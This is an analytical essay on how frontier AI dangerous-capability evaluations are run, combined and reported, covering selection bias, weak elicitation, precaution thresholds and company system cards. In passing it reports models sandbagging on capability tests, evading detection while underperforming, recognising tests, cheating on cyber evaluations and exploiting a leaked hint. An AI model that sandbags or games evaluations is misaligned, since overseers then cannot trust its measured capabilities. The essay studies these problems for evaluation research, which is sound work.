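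Older models gained less from long runs, so low limits caused smaller errors. The error is likely to grow as models improve if evaluators keep their budgets fixed. It doesn't affect every kind of test; on a set of healthcare questions, all the models stopped improving within their usual budgets. AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work.

### Models that recognise a test

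A model might also score low because it is holding back, which researchers call sandbagging. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some models have scored lower than usual on capability tests in experiments where researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions.

To do this on its own initiative, a model would first have to notice that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but mentioned being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators who look for such remarks would therefore miss most cases in which the model notices a test.

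They may not be able to spot sandbagging in the model's written reasoning either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which the company instructed the model to underperform and avoid detection, and the model succeeded. Transformer quotes OpenAI as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it".

None of this shows that Astra or Opus 4.6 has sandbagged on a dangerous-capability evaluation without being told to. There is also evidence that recognising a test often changes a model's behaviour little. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites a study in which the ability to recognise a test varied independently of the ability to act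 on that recognition.

Even a modest chance of sandbagging limits how reassuring a low score can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a dangerous model would perform exactly like a harmless one throughout the suite. If the ordinary likelihood ratio is L, the corrected one is 0.8L + 0.2. For five passes and five fails, the correction raises the ratio from 0.13 to 0.31 and the probability of danger from 1.4% to 3.3%. The corrected ratio is never below 0.2, so no number of fails can reduce the odds of danger more than fivefold.

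Cheating can also make models look more capable than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal through a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules, such as looking up the solution online. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it in some of its cybersecurity evaluations. The Decoder reports that the rate of attempts, not successes, ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI reviews the records by hand so that cheating doesn't inflate its published results. Evaluators who skip that review may count some of these runs as real passes.

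Both kinds of error can occur in a single test. The setup error mentioned earlier, in AISI's Zero Energy test, was a misconfigured router. It let the models fake connections from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer machines. However, Help Net Security also reports that AISI thinks better tools, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved the results. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* adds that AISI regards the results as the minimum of what the models can do. That is plausible for their general skill, but they might have succeeded less often with the router set up correctly.

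### Why the two errors don't cancel out

If selection makes scores too high and weak elicitation makes them too low, both errors still need correcting. They have unrelated causes, so they would cancel out only by coincidence.

Suppose evaluators test two models on ten evaluations of 100 tasks each. The first model can solve at most 30% of the tasks, and the evaluators elicit all of that ability. The second could solve 50%, but weak elicitation brings out only 30%. As calculated earlier, the highest of ten scores with a true rate of 30% averages about 37%, so both models get the same headline score, which is 7 points too high for the first and 13 points too low for the second. Correcting for selection lowers both scores to 30%. That is correct for the first model but too low for the second, which still needs better elicitation.

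Selecting the highest score can't make up for a large elicitation gap. If a model's expected score is 5% on each of ten evaluations because it lacks the right tools, its highest measured score will average only about 8%. GPT-4 Turbo's score on Meta's tests rose from 0.05 to 0.71 when it was given tools.

The errors can also affect different evaluations. Suppose weak tools hide a model's ability to find software flaws, while a lucky run gives it a high score for phishing. An analyst who picks the highest score will then report the phishing result and leave out the software-flaw result, which should have caused concern.

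More data also reduces one error more than the other. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the overshoot from selection, but if elicitation is weak, adding tasks makes the estimate more precise without correcting its downward bias.

They should therefore correct for selection and improve elicitation as separate steps, and improve elicitation across the whole suite. If they retest only the evaluations with disappointing scores and keep whichever result is higher, they will introduce new inflation while closing the elicitation gap.

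### When precautions are worth their cost

Whether a given probability of danger justifies precautions depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a missed danger causes a loss of 20, and let p be the probability that the model is dangerous. Assume that precautions would prevent the harm completely.

- With precautions, the expected cost is 1 − p, because they are wasted if the model is harmless.
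- Without precautions, the expected cost is 20p.

Precautions are better when 20p > 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21 (about 5%). In general, if a missed danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(R + 1).

The next table applies this threshold to the same five passes and five fails, starting from a 10% probability of danger.

| How the analyst combines the results | Probability of danger | Precautions? |
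|---|---|---|
| Counts only the five passes | 78% | Yes |
| Corrects the best subset for the search | 11% | Yes |
| Averages over all subsets | 10% | Yes |
| Uses all ten, with a 20% chance of sandbagging | 3.3% | No |
| Uses all ten | 1.4% | No |

Correcting the 78% for selection lowers it to 10% or 11%, which still justifies precautions, as did the starting probability of 10% before any testing. The correction removes false evidence of danger but doesn't provide evidence of safety. To get below 5%, the analyst needs to know that the fails are informative, as in the last row, where a dangerous model would usually have passed most of the ten evaluations.

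The factor of 20 is an assumption, and a different factor could change the answer. At a 1.4% probability of danger, precautions are worthwhile if a missed danger is more than 68 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be realistic for the harms in OpenAI's framework, which involve thousands of deaths. If the factor were 1,000, the threshold for precautions would be 0.1%. Five straight fails would then clear a model that started at 10%, if sandbagging were impossible. With a 20% chance of sandbagging, no number of fails would be enough, because the probability of danger could never fall below about 2.2%.

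Precautions also differ in cost and effectiveness. Extra monitoring that costs a tenth as much as a delayed release is worthwhile at a tenth of the odds, or a probability of about 0.5%. If a precaution would prevent only half the harm, the threshold rises from 5% to about 9%. At a probability of 1.4%, decision makers could therefore add monitoring without delaying the release.

### Caution in the estimate or in the decision

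It is usually better to estimate the danger as accurately as possible and take precautions at a low probability than to raise the estimate itself, because several people may use the same estimate for decisions with different stakes. A probability of 11% justifies precautions if a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 5 times as bad, because the probability would then have to be above 17%. If evaluators have already raised the figure, someone who receives it can't tell whether the original estimate justifies precautions in their own case.

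Hidden caution also compounds. Suppose the evaluators, their manager and a safety committee each double the odds of danger in turn, to be safe. Together they raise a probability of 1.4% to about 10%, though each thinks their own adjustment was small. If the board then applies a low threshold as well, it counts the harm from a missed danger twice.

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra without claiming that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. The company could justify the pause by the stakes, even though further tests might still change its estimate of the model's capabilities.

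A reasonable case can be made for building some caution into the estimate anyway. Many safety frameworks base decisions on whether scores cross fixed thresholds, so a score that is too low may lead directly to a release. The people who ran the tests usually know best how weak the elicitation was, and a warning in the text is easier to ignore than a higher score. Managers under pressure to release a model may also find it easier to relax a threshold than to dispute a score.

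OpenAI does something like this in its biology tests. A model that refuses to answer may know the answer, so the company counts refusals as successes and treats the result as an upper bound. This reduces the risk of missing an ability hidden by refusals, but it makes scores harder to compare across models. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and its scores jumped. OpenAI attributes the jump mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

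Evaluators can resolve part of the disagreement by separating known errors from caution. If they have good reason to think that an attacker with better tools would score 20 points higher, they should include those 20 points in their best estimate of what an attacker could achieve. This makes the estimate more accurate, and it would be right even if a missed danger were no worse than a false alarm. If a fixed rule leaves no other place for caution, evaluators can publish an upper bound next to the best estimate and apply the rule to that bound.

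Inflation from selection is a poor substitute for either, because its size does not depend on how much the tests missed. In the pass-or-fail example, choosing the best subset multiplies a harmless model's average evidence of danger by 5.4 in a suite of five evaluations, 29 in one of ten and more than 800 in one of twenty. Evaluators who relied on this inflation as a safety margin would be most cautious about the models they had tested most thoroughly.

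## How developers and institutes report combined evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish reports on their new models. At all three companies, people weigh the test results and reach a verdict without following a published formula. OpenAI describes its biology tests in enough detail for readers to compare its verdict with the verdicts that several fixed rules would have produced.

### OpenAI's biology tests

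In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports four biology evaluations for each of its two levels of concern. A model at the High level could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the Critical level it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without human help. Every evaluation has an alarm line. These are the results for the High level:

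| What the test covers | Questions | Alarm line | Original score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology problems, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Know-how that is hard to find in writing | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

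Astra is above the line on three of the four tests in the last column. OpenAI relies on that column and, as a precaution, treats the model as High. It says that laboratory studies of how much the model helps people could still change this conclusion.

The treatment of refusals matters most on the know-how test. Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, well below the line. OpenAI classed another 16 answers as refusals or deliberately incomplete, and counting those as correct gives 54. Leaving the 16 out, as the nonprofit SecureBio does in its own tests of Astra, gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, about one standard error above the line. On the other three tests too, leaving out refusals puts Astra on the same side of the line as OpenAI's method does. The count of three therefore doesn't depend on assuming that the model knows everything it refuses to answer.

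The virology questions come from SecureBio. Anthropic sets its alarm line at the experts' average score, 22.1%. OpenAI sets its line at 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A model that scored 27% would be above Anthropic's line and below OpenAI's. Astra and Claude Mythos 5.1 both scored more than 55%, so the difference doesn't affect either verdict.

Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests for the Critical level, and OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. Astra came closest on predicting which variants of a virus shell will package properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. On predicting which bat coronaviruses can enter which mammals' cells, it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary. It found them difficult to set for three of the four tests and relied on internal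 discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI also gave three of the Critical tests to a version of Astra that it had trained not to refuse. On a test about changes to a human protein, the two versions scored 0.40 and 0.35, and OpenAI's summary uses the higher score. Taking the higher of two noisy scores slightly overstates the ability, but OpenAI claims that Astra lacks the ability, so using the higher score makes that claim harder to support.

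### What fixed rules would have given

OpenAI does not state a minimum number of lines that a model must cross to reach the High level. The table below applies five possible rules to OpenAI's four results. I calculated the pooled scores myself, treating every question as one independent pass-or-fail attempt.

| Rule for treating the model as High | Original scores | Refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|
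| At least one line crossed | Yes | Yes |
| At least three lines crossed | No (two) | Yes (three) |
| All four lines crossed | No | No |
| Pooled score above 1.64 | Yes (3.4) | Yes (9.8) |
| Pooled score above 1.64, leaving out virology | No (−1.6) | Yes (4.1) |

The virology test dominates the pooled score because it has the most questions and Astra scored furthest above the line on it. With the original scores, its z-score is 9.6, while the other three z-scores add up to −2.7. An analyst who thought the virology test had little to do with real laboratory work could drop it and reverse the verdict.

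OpenAI's written results for these tests have no confidence intervals. Readers can calculate rough ones from the number of questions, but these can mislead. The 156 questions about unpublished protocols come from 52 protocols, with three questions on each. If a model always gets all three right or all three wrong, the test provides only as much information as 52 independent questions, and the z-score for Astra's original result falls from 3.1 to 1.8.

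### Retired tests

OpenAI is retiring two older tests for the Critical level and has published their results one last time. Astra scored 0% on one and 11% on the other, against thresholds of 30% and 90%, so including them would not have changed the verdict. OpenAI says it was working on replacements before it began testing Astra, which makes it less likely that the scores influenced the decision to retire the old tests.

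The company had good reasons to drop both. In one test, a model had to pick out working protein designs from five candidates without being told how many worked. Some early versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. The other test scored DNA designs by comparing them with a computer model's predictions, so a high score might only mean that Astra had reproduced that model's mistakes.

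OpenAI may also retire the know-how test and the one on unpublished protocols because they could be saturated, meaning that strong models all score too high for the tests to tell them apart. A saturated test can still show that a model is above the line, and Astra is above it on both tests when refusals count as correct. If OpenAI drops them without replacing them, a future model with the same scores as Astra would be above the line on one test out of two instead of three out of four.

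Anthropic plans to retire its DNA-screening test, the only automated biology test on which Mythos 5.1 scored below the threshold. Removing it would raise the share of automated biology tests on which the model reaches the threshold.

### Anthropic's expert teams and Google's capability levels

For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic also had expert teams work with the model on difficult research scenarios. thezvi quotes some of the results. In a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. In another about rare earths, 14 of 16 said the same. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports produced with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. These figures are people's estimates of what would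 have happened without the model, not measurements.

No report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Luck tends to push up the highest of several scores, so a low maximum is stronger evidence of a weakness than a low average would be. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.2 overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers of only superficial relevance. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached CB-2, its second threshold for biology.

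Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) separately assesses the model against two kinds of threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that Google added "tracked" capability levels as early warnings, to catch significant risks before a model reaches a "critical" level. The company has revised its framework several times since first publishing it in May 2024, so readers who compare its verdicts on two models need to check which version applied to each.

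In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator thezvi notes that Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds, and complains that he often could not tell what a score meant. He also accuses Google of switching between two older models for comparison so that Argon always came out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), which is not a dangerous capability, but the same practice would inflate evidence of danger. If two older models are equally good, comparing a new one with whichever scored lower overstates its improvement by 0.56 standard errors on average.

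The table compares the three companies' reports on biology and related threats.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Eight tests, two more being retired, outside testing | Four automated tests (5.1), exercise with expert teams (5.2) | Assessments for critical and tracked levels, fixed question sets, outside testing |
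| Alarm lines | On all ten tests | On all four automated tests | Alert thresholds |
| Outcome | Three of four High lines crossed, no Critical line crossed | Three of four lines crossed (5.1), CB-2 not reached (5.2) | Several thresholds not ruled out, across all threats |
| How people reach the verdict | Count the crossed lines, then judge | Judge the evidence as a whole | Partly by subjective analysis |
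| Doubts covered | Refusals, saturation, a leaked hint | Whether designs would work, feasibility of plans | Models that notice tests or underperform deliberately |
| Where selection could enter | Retiring tests that the model passes, changing preliminary lines | Retiring a test that the model fails, deciding which results matter most | Choosing which older model to compare with |

The last row lists opportunities for selection, but there is no evidence that any company used them to get the verdict it wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic published the scores from the tests they are dropping, so readers can redo the count.

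### Demonstrations instead of alarm lines

OpenAI reached its Critical verdict on Astra's cybersecurity skills by combining results from six automated benchmarks with assessments by its own experts and by Irregular. It doesn't say what score on each benchmark would be cause for alarm.

In ExploitBench, one of the six, a model must turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warns that this may be inflated because it could have seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different one and used that instead. The scoring is also generous, because a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts takes control of the program. A model that succeeds in 20% of independent attempts on each flaw would get full credit for 67% of the flaws.

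OpenAI therefore built a second version using only flaws that became public after Astra's training cutoff. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. On another new benchmark, modelled on software in OpenAI's systems, Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one.

The expert assessments bear most directly on the definition of Critical, which requires a model to attack hardened systems without human help. The experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools. They supervised it for safety but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public release's protections, so they had Astra try the public release, which it broke into after another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12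 hours.

Irregular's results are less clear-cut. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. An analyst would have called Astra Critical if they accepted a single convincing demonstration, but not if they required every source to agree.

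OpenAI's approach is more sensible here, because failures against some hardened targets don't cancel successes against others. OpenAI says that Astra can attack "many" well-protected systems, which is the first of the two ways to reach Critical, but its experts describe successes against only two such systems. Extending the conclusion from two to many requires a judgement about how similar other systems are, which no statistical correction could replace. The second way is to carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal, and it doesn't require success against many systems.

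### One demanding test with stated conditions

In December 2026 AISI published its results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the simulated company network described earlier. The institute spent five months building the network and, according to Engadget, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. That prediction makes it unlikely that AISI picked the test because it expected an alarming result.

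GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. A model with a true success rate of 78% would do that only 5% of the time, so 78% is a reasonable lower bound for its success rate under these conditions. For GPT-6 Astra, AISI excluded one of the 12 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem had cut it short, and the model succeeded in the other 11. The lower bound is 76% without the excluded run and would be 66% if that run counted as a failure. AISI disclosed the exclusion, so anyone can check that it makes little difference.

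Repeated runs can't correct for conditions that all of them share. Mathur quotes AISI as saying that the setup error described earlier put the models in "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside. Twelve successes from that position are weak evidence of how often the models would succeed from outside. AISI plans to test both starting points in the next version.

Help Net Security lists several other conditions that favoured the models. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no real users. It also had no cloud services, which AISI calls unusual for a company today. On the other hand, the models worked offline, without human help, and were given only a goal. AISI reported these conditions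 alongside the result without adjusting the score for them, so readers can decide which ones matter for the networks they care about.

The Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro reports in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* that AISI sees the models' behaviour as support for OpenAI's Critical rating. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team.

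For its older 32-step attack, AISI published each model's average progress with a shaded band from the worst run to the best. The band's width depends on both how much the runs vary and how many there are. For some models, AISI had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. If results vary by the same amount throughout and follow a normal curve, the drop in runs alone narrows the band by about a third. AISI marks where the number of runs falls, so readers need not mistake the narrower band for more consistent performance.

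### When a company can't rule danger out

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. These are for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic called the decision a precaution. It didn't claim that Opus 4 could give such help, but the model's results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule it out.

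Anthropic had run a broad suite of evaluations, including trials of how much the model helps people plan to acquire a weapon, probing by experts, virology tasks, knowledge questions, a test of evading DNA screening and several general biology tests. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg ask how Anthropic got from these results to its conclusion. They also ask whether such evaluations measure what matters, a model's potential to help amateurs develop biological weapons.

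The threshold is about what a person can do with the model's help, but most of the suite doesn't measure that directly. Knowledge questions test what the model can answer, so a high score doesn't show whether an amateur could use the answers in a laboratory. Only the trials with people measure the added help, and even there, a good plan doesn't show that the participant could build a working weapon. A better method of combining the scores would not have solved this problem.

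The evaluations did distinguish between models, though. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time and released it under the lower ASL-2 standard. If no capable model could pass the suite, the public would have learned almost nothing about Opus 4 from "we can't rule it out."

A verdict that a company can't rule out a danger is fairly safe from the type of selection that exaggerates danger, because the company only has to admit doubt. But the verdict is vague, since a company could give it whether it thinks the probability is 5% or 60%. OpenAI used nearly the same words about Astra in August 2026 and confirmed the capability less than a month later. Readers who have to weigh the burden of precautions need at least a rough probability, which this wording doesn't give them.

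### An attempt to weigh evidence formally

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers don't share. Six outside reviewers examined the argument over three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe how two of them tried to weigh the evidence formally.

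For each claim in the safety case, the two reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. A likelihood ratio expresses this comparison as a number, but the reviewers decided not to publish numbers. They found the required probabilities highly subjective. The pieces of evidence also overlapped, so multiplying their ratios would have counted some evidence twice. And the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right abilities and whether the results would carry over to real use.

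They instead rated the evidence in words, on a five-category scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. In their view, the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked expert-level stealth on the tasks Google had designed, but only weakly supported the broader claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Barrett and colleagues valued the exercise because it forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but they did not find its outputs directly useful. They still recommend that other reviewers try it if they have time. The separate ratings for the narrow and broad claims seem more useful than Barrett and colleagues judged, because the ratings show that more tests of the same kind would mainly strengthen the claim that is already better supported.

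### Combining cyber evidence in a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can handle the overlap that troubled the reviewers. It is a diagram of uncertain facts, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each fact given its causes. In a cybersecurity suite, arrows could run from "the model is dangerous" to every test result, and from "the grader is lenient" to the result of every test that grader marks.

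Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a dangerous model passes each test 80% of the time and a harmless one 40% of the time, and that a model passes five tests out of five. With a fair grader the likelihood ratio is 32. Now suppose one grader marked all five tests, and there is a 20% chance that this grader is lenient. A lenient grader would pass a dangerous model 95% of the time and a harmless one 85% of the time. The probabilities of five passes are then:

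- for a dangerous model, 0.8 × 0.8⁵ + 0.2 × 0.95⁵ = 0.417
- for a harmless model, 0.8 × 0.4⁵ + 0.2 × 0.85⁵ = 0.097

The likelihood ratio is 4.3, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 32%. An analyst who allowed for leniency in each test separately, as if each had its own grader, would get a ratio of 14. That is too high because the tests share a grader, and if that grader is lenient, its leniency could account for all five passes.

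The network also updates the probabilities of the other facts in the diagram. Five passes raise the probability that the grader is lenient from 20% to 74%, so the evaluators should first have someone else check the marking. The ratio goes back up to 32 if the grader turns out to be fair and falls to 1.7 if the grader is lenient.

The probabilities in a network are still subjective. The ratio would be 11 if the chance of leniency were 5% instead of 20%, and 2.8 if it were 40%. Larger networks also need many more probabilities. If each of ten tests depends on four yes-or-no facts (danger, the grader, the tools and whether the model recognises the test), each test needs a pass rate for 16 combinations, or 160 in total. Evaluators could measure a few of these and would have to estimate the rest.

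A Bayesian network also can't determine what a test result means for the real world. Suppose experts think a model that always breaks into a simulated network has a 40% chance of being able to break into a defended company. They can put the 40% in the diagram, but a hundred more successes in the same simulation would not change that estimate.

Networks are therefore most useful when evaluators know that results share a cause and have some data on it, such as answers that two graders have marked independently. Without such data, building a network still makes evaluators write down their assumptions, as the formal exercise did for the reviewers of Google's safety case. In that case, they should publish a range of results, here roughly 3 to 11, instead of a single figure.

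### Expert judgement against a fixed formula

People can notice when a result is misleading. OpenAI's staff spotted the hint in the variable name, the remembered browser flaw and the missing protections in the first browser test. A formula written before testing would have counted all three results at face value unless somebody had foreseen the problems.

Labels that a formula relies on can also be wrong. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium ones and 39% of the Hard ones. Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. A formula that gave extra points for challenges labeled as harder would have relied on an order of difficulty that neither model's results follow.

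When a committee judges the evidence by reading and discussing 200 pages, nobody knows how often it goes wrong. A formula's false alarm rate, by contrast, is easy to calculate. If a model is exactly on the line in four independent tests, a rule that requires at least three scores above the line raises a false alarm 31% of the time. Requiring each of those scores to be two standard errors above the line reduces this to about 1 in 22,000, but the rule then misses dangerous models more often.

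Experts who read the same evidence can also disagree and have no way to settle the disagreement. thezvi accepts Anthropic's verdict on biology but strongly disputes its conclusion that Mythos 5.2 doesn't reach one of the company's autonomy thresholds. He points to METR's estimate that AI speeds up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If Anthropic had named a factor in advance, he and the company could at least have argued about whether the model had reached it.

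Experts should decide whether each result is valid, preferably before they know how it affects the total. A rule fixed in advance should then combine the valid results. If decision makers overrule it, as they sometimes should after a convincing demonstration, they can publish both the rule's output and their reasons.

Companies could also test their expert panels by giving them results from older models whose abilities are now well understood, with the names removed, and counting the mistakes. If a panel raised no false alarms on 20 harmless models, its false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, but no one has even that much information about such panels today.

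## Writing a combined report and checking one

A company that fixes its rules before testing still has to convince outsiders that it did so and that its report leaves nothing out. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard with 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological evaluations, after consulting 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. Readers grade each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied. The grades measure how fully a company describes its evaluations, so a report that fully describes a poor test can still satisfy every criterion.

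### The criteria that expose selection

Several of the criteria make it harder to pick results without readers noticing.

| What the report must state | What a reader can then detect |
|---|---|
| Which scores would rule a capability in or out, and whether the evaluators set them before the run | An alarm line that somebody chose to fit the result |
| The average score, the highest or both, with a reason for the choice | A lucky run that stands for typical performance |
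| A confidence interval and the number of runs | A difference that chance could explain |
| Results under other test conditions, or a statement that there were none | A setup that somebody picked for its result |
| What evidence would have changed the conclusion | A verdict that no result could have overturned |
| Whether the evaluators registered that evidence in advance, publicly or with a credible third party | A standard that somebody wrote afterwards |

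McCaslin and colleagues illustrate each criterion with invented text. In one example, a model averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a best run of 68.8%. If the runs differed only by luck, the best of ten would average about 60%, so 68.8% suggests another cause. In the example, the cause is a slightly more academic prompt used in that run. A reader who knew only the highest score couldn't have told whether it came from a better prompt or from luck.

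A comparison of test conditions can also mislead when the scoring method changes. In another example, a model with extra software support averages 52.6% over five runs. In the next row it scores 63.7%, but the evaluators have both raised the limit on computing and reported the best of five runs instead of the average. The reader can't tell how much of the 11-point gain came from the extra computing.

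### What STREAM leaves open about combining results

STREAM doesn't prescribe a rule for combining evaluations. A company has to explain how much each evaluation contributed to its conclusion. If it used a rule such as "three of five", it only has to state the rule.

The sample text for the criterion on changing the conclusion contains such a rule. The company would raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions held, and it gave this rule to the British and American government institutes before testing. If a harmless model had an independent 10% chance of meeting each condition, this rule would raise a false alarm 0.9% of the time, compared with 41% for a rule that required only one condition.

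One of the five conditions in the sample is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, with no total number of benchmarks given. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of beating the average expert on each benchmark, it meets this condition 8% of the time with five benchmarks and 61% of the time with twenty. A company could register the rule in advance and still make the condition much easier to meet by adding benchmarks.

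None of the 28 criteria requires a list of every evaluation the company ran. Readers grade most criteria separately for each evaluation in the report, so a company loses no marks for an evaluation it leaves out. It could improve its grades by leaving out those it documented badly.

The first version also covers only benchmarks, not trials with people or probing by experts. Ho and Berg found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

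### How three company reports did

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They sent their grades to the companies for comment before finishing. All three researchers had helped to write STREAM. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest in October 2025.

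Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, another eight only partly, and seven by none.

No company stated what combination of results would have led it to a different verdict. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't explain how it would weigh a mix of results above and below them. Reed and colleagues recommend that companies publish in advance an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and revise it openly if they learn more. They don't insist on a binding formula, because the science is young and a company may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole.

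They also found a case in which an easier version of a test hid an improvement. OpenAI gave o3 the virology test in a form with one correct answer per question, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later ran a harder form, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. SecureBio recommended the harder form only after OpenAI's report came out, so this isn't evidence that OpenAI picked the easier one for its result.

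The choice of comparison can have a similar effect. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outscored them on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. All three reports came out before STREAM, and companies have since changed what they publish.

### Lists, plans and rules in three other documents

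*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform that gathers published results on thousands of models into one format. *Best Practice* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators on automated tests and is hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute. The European Commission invites companies to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out what signatories must report about their most capable models.

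| | Full list of evaluations | Plan made in advance | Rule for combining evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Not required | Report must state whether one exists | Any, if stated |
| Reuel and colleagues | Published results only | Left to separate registries | None |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | Not required, but evaluators record discarded settings | Recommended | None |
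| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* | All relevant results, for the regulator | Risk tiers, but not a test plan | Only for showing that a model is as safe as an older one |

Only the EU code comes close to requiring a full list. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office all results relevant to understanding the risk, although they have some discretion over what counts as relevant. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office may ask for more. Five samples have a 67% chance of revealing a fault that affects 20% of outputs, but only a 10% chance if it affects 2%.

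Reuel and colleagues' platform can't show unpublished results, but it reveals other gaps. In about 102,000 results, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had scores from only one organisation, so readers had no second score to check against. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. The platform also traces each number in a combined score back to the benchmark, the part of the benchmark and the scoring method that produced it.

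The international network calls it best practice to agree on the experiments and draft the report before getting access to the model, but it says so only in its list of terms. Its main advice is on elicitation: evaluators should record every setting they tried and discarded, tune prompts on 70–80% of the tasks and take the score from the rest. The network treats these percentages as a starting point. For an evaluation with 100 tasks, scoring only the remaining 20–30 would raise the standard error from 5 points to about 10. The network treats the interpretation of results as outside the document's scope.

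The EU code requires signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. They must also name foreseeable conditions under which their case for the model's safety would no longer hold. If they update a report, they must include a log of what changed and why, which would help the AI Office notice if they had moved an alarm line. The provisions on model evaluations don't require them to commit in advance to a list of tests or a rule for combining their results.

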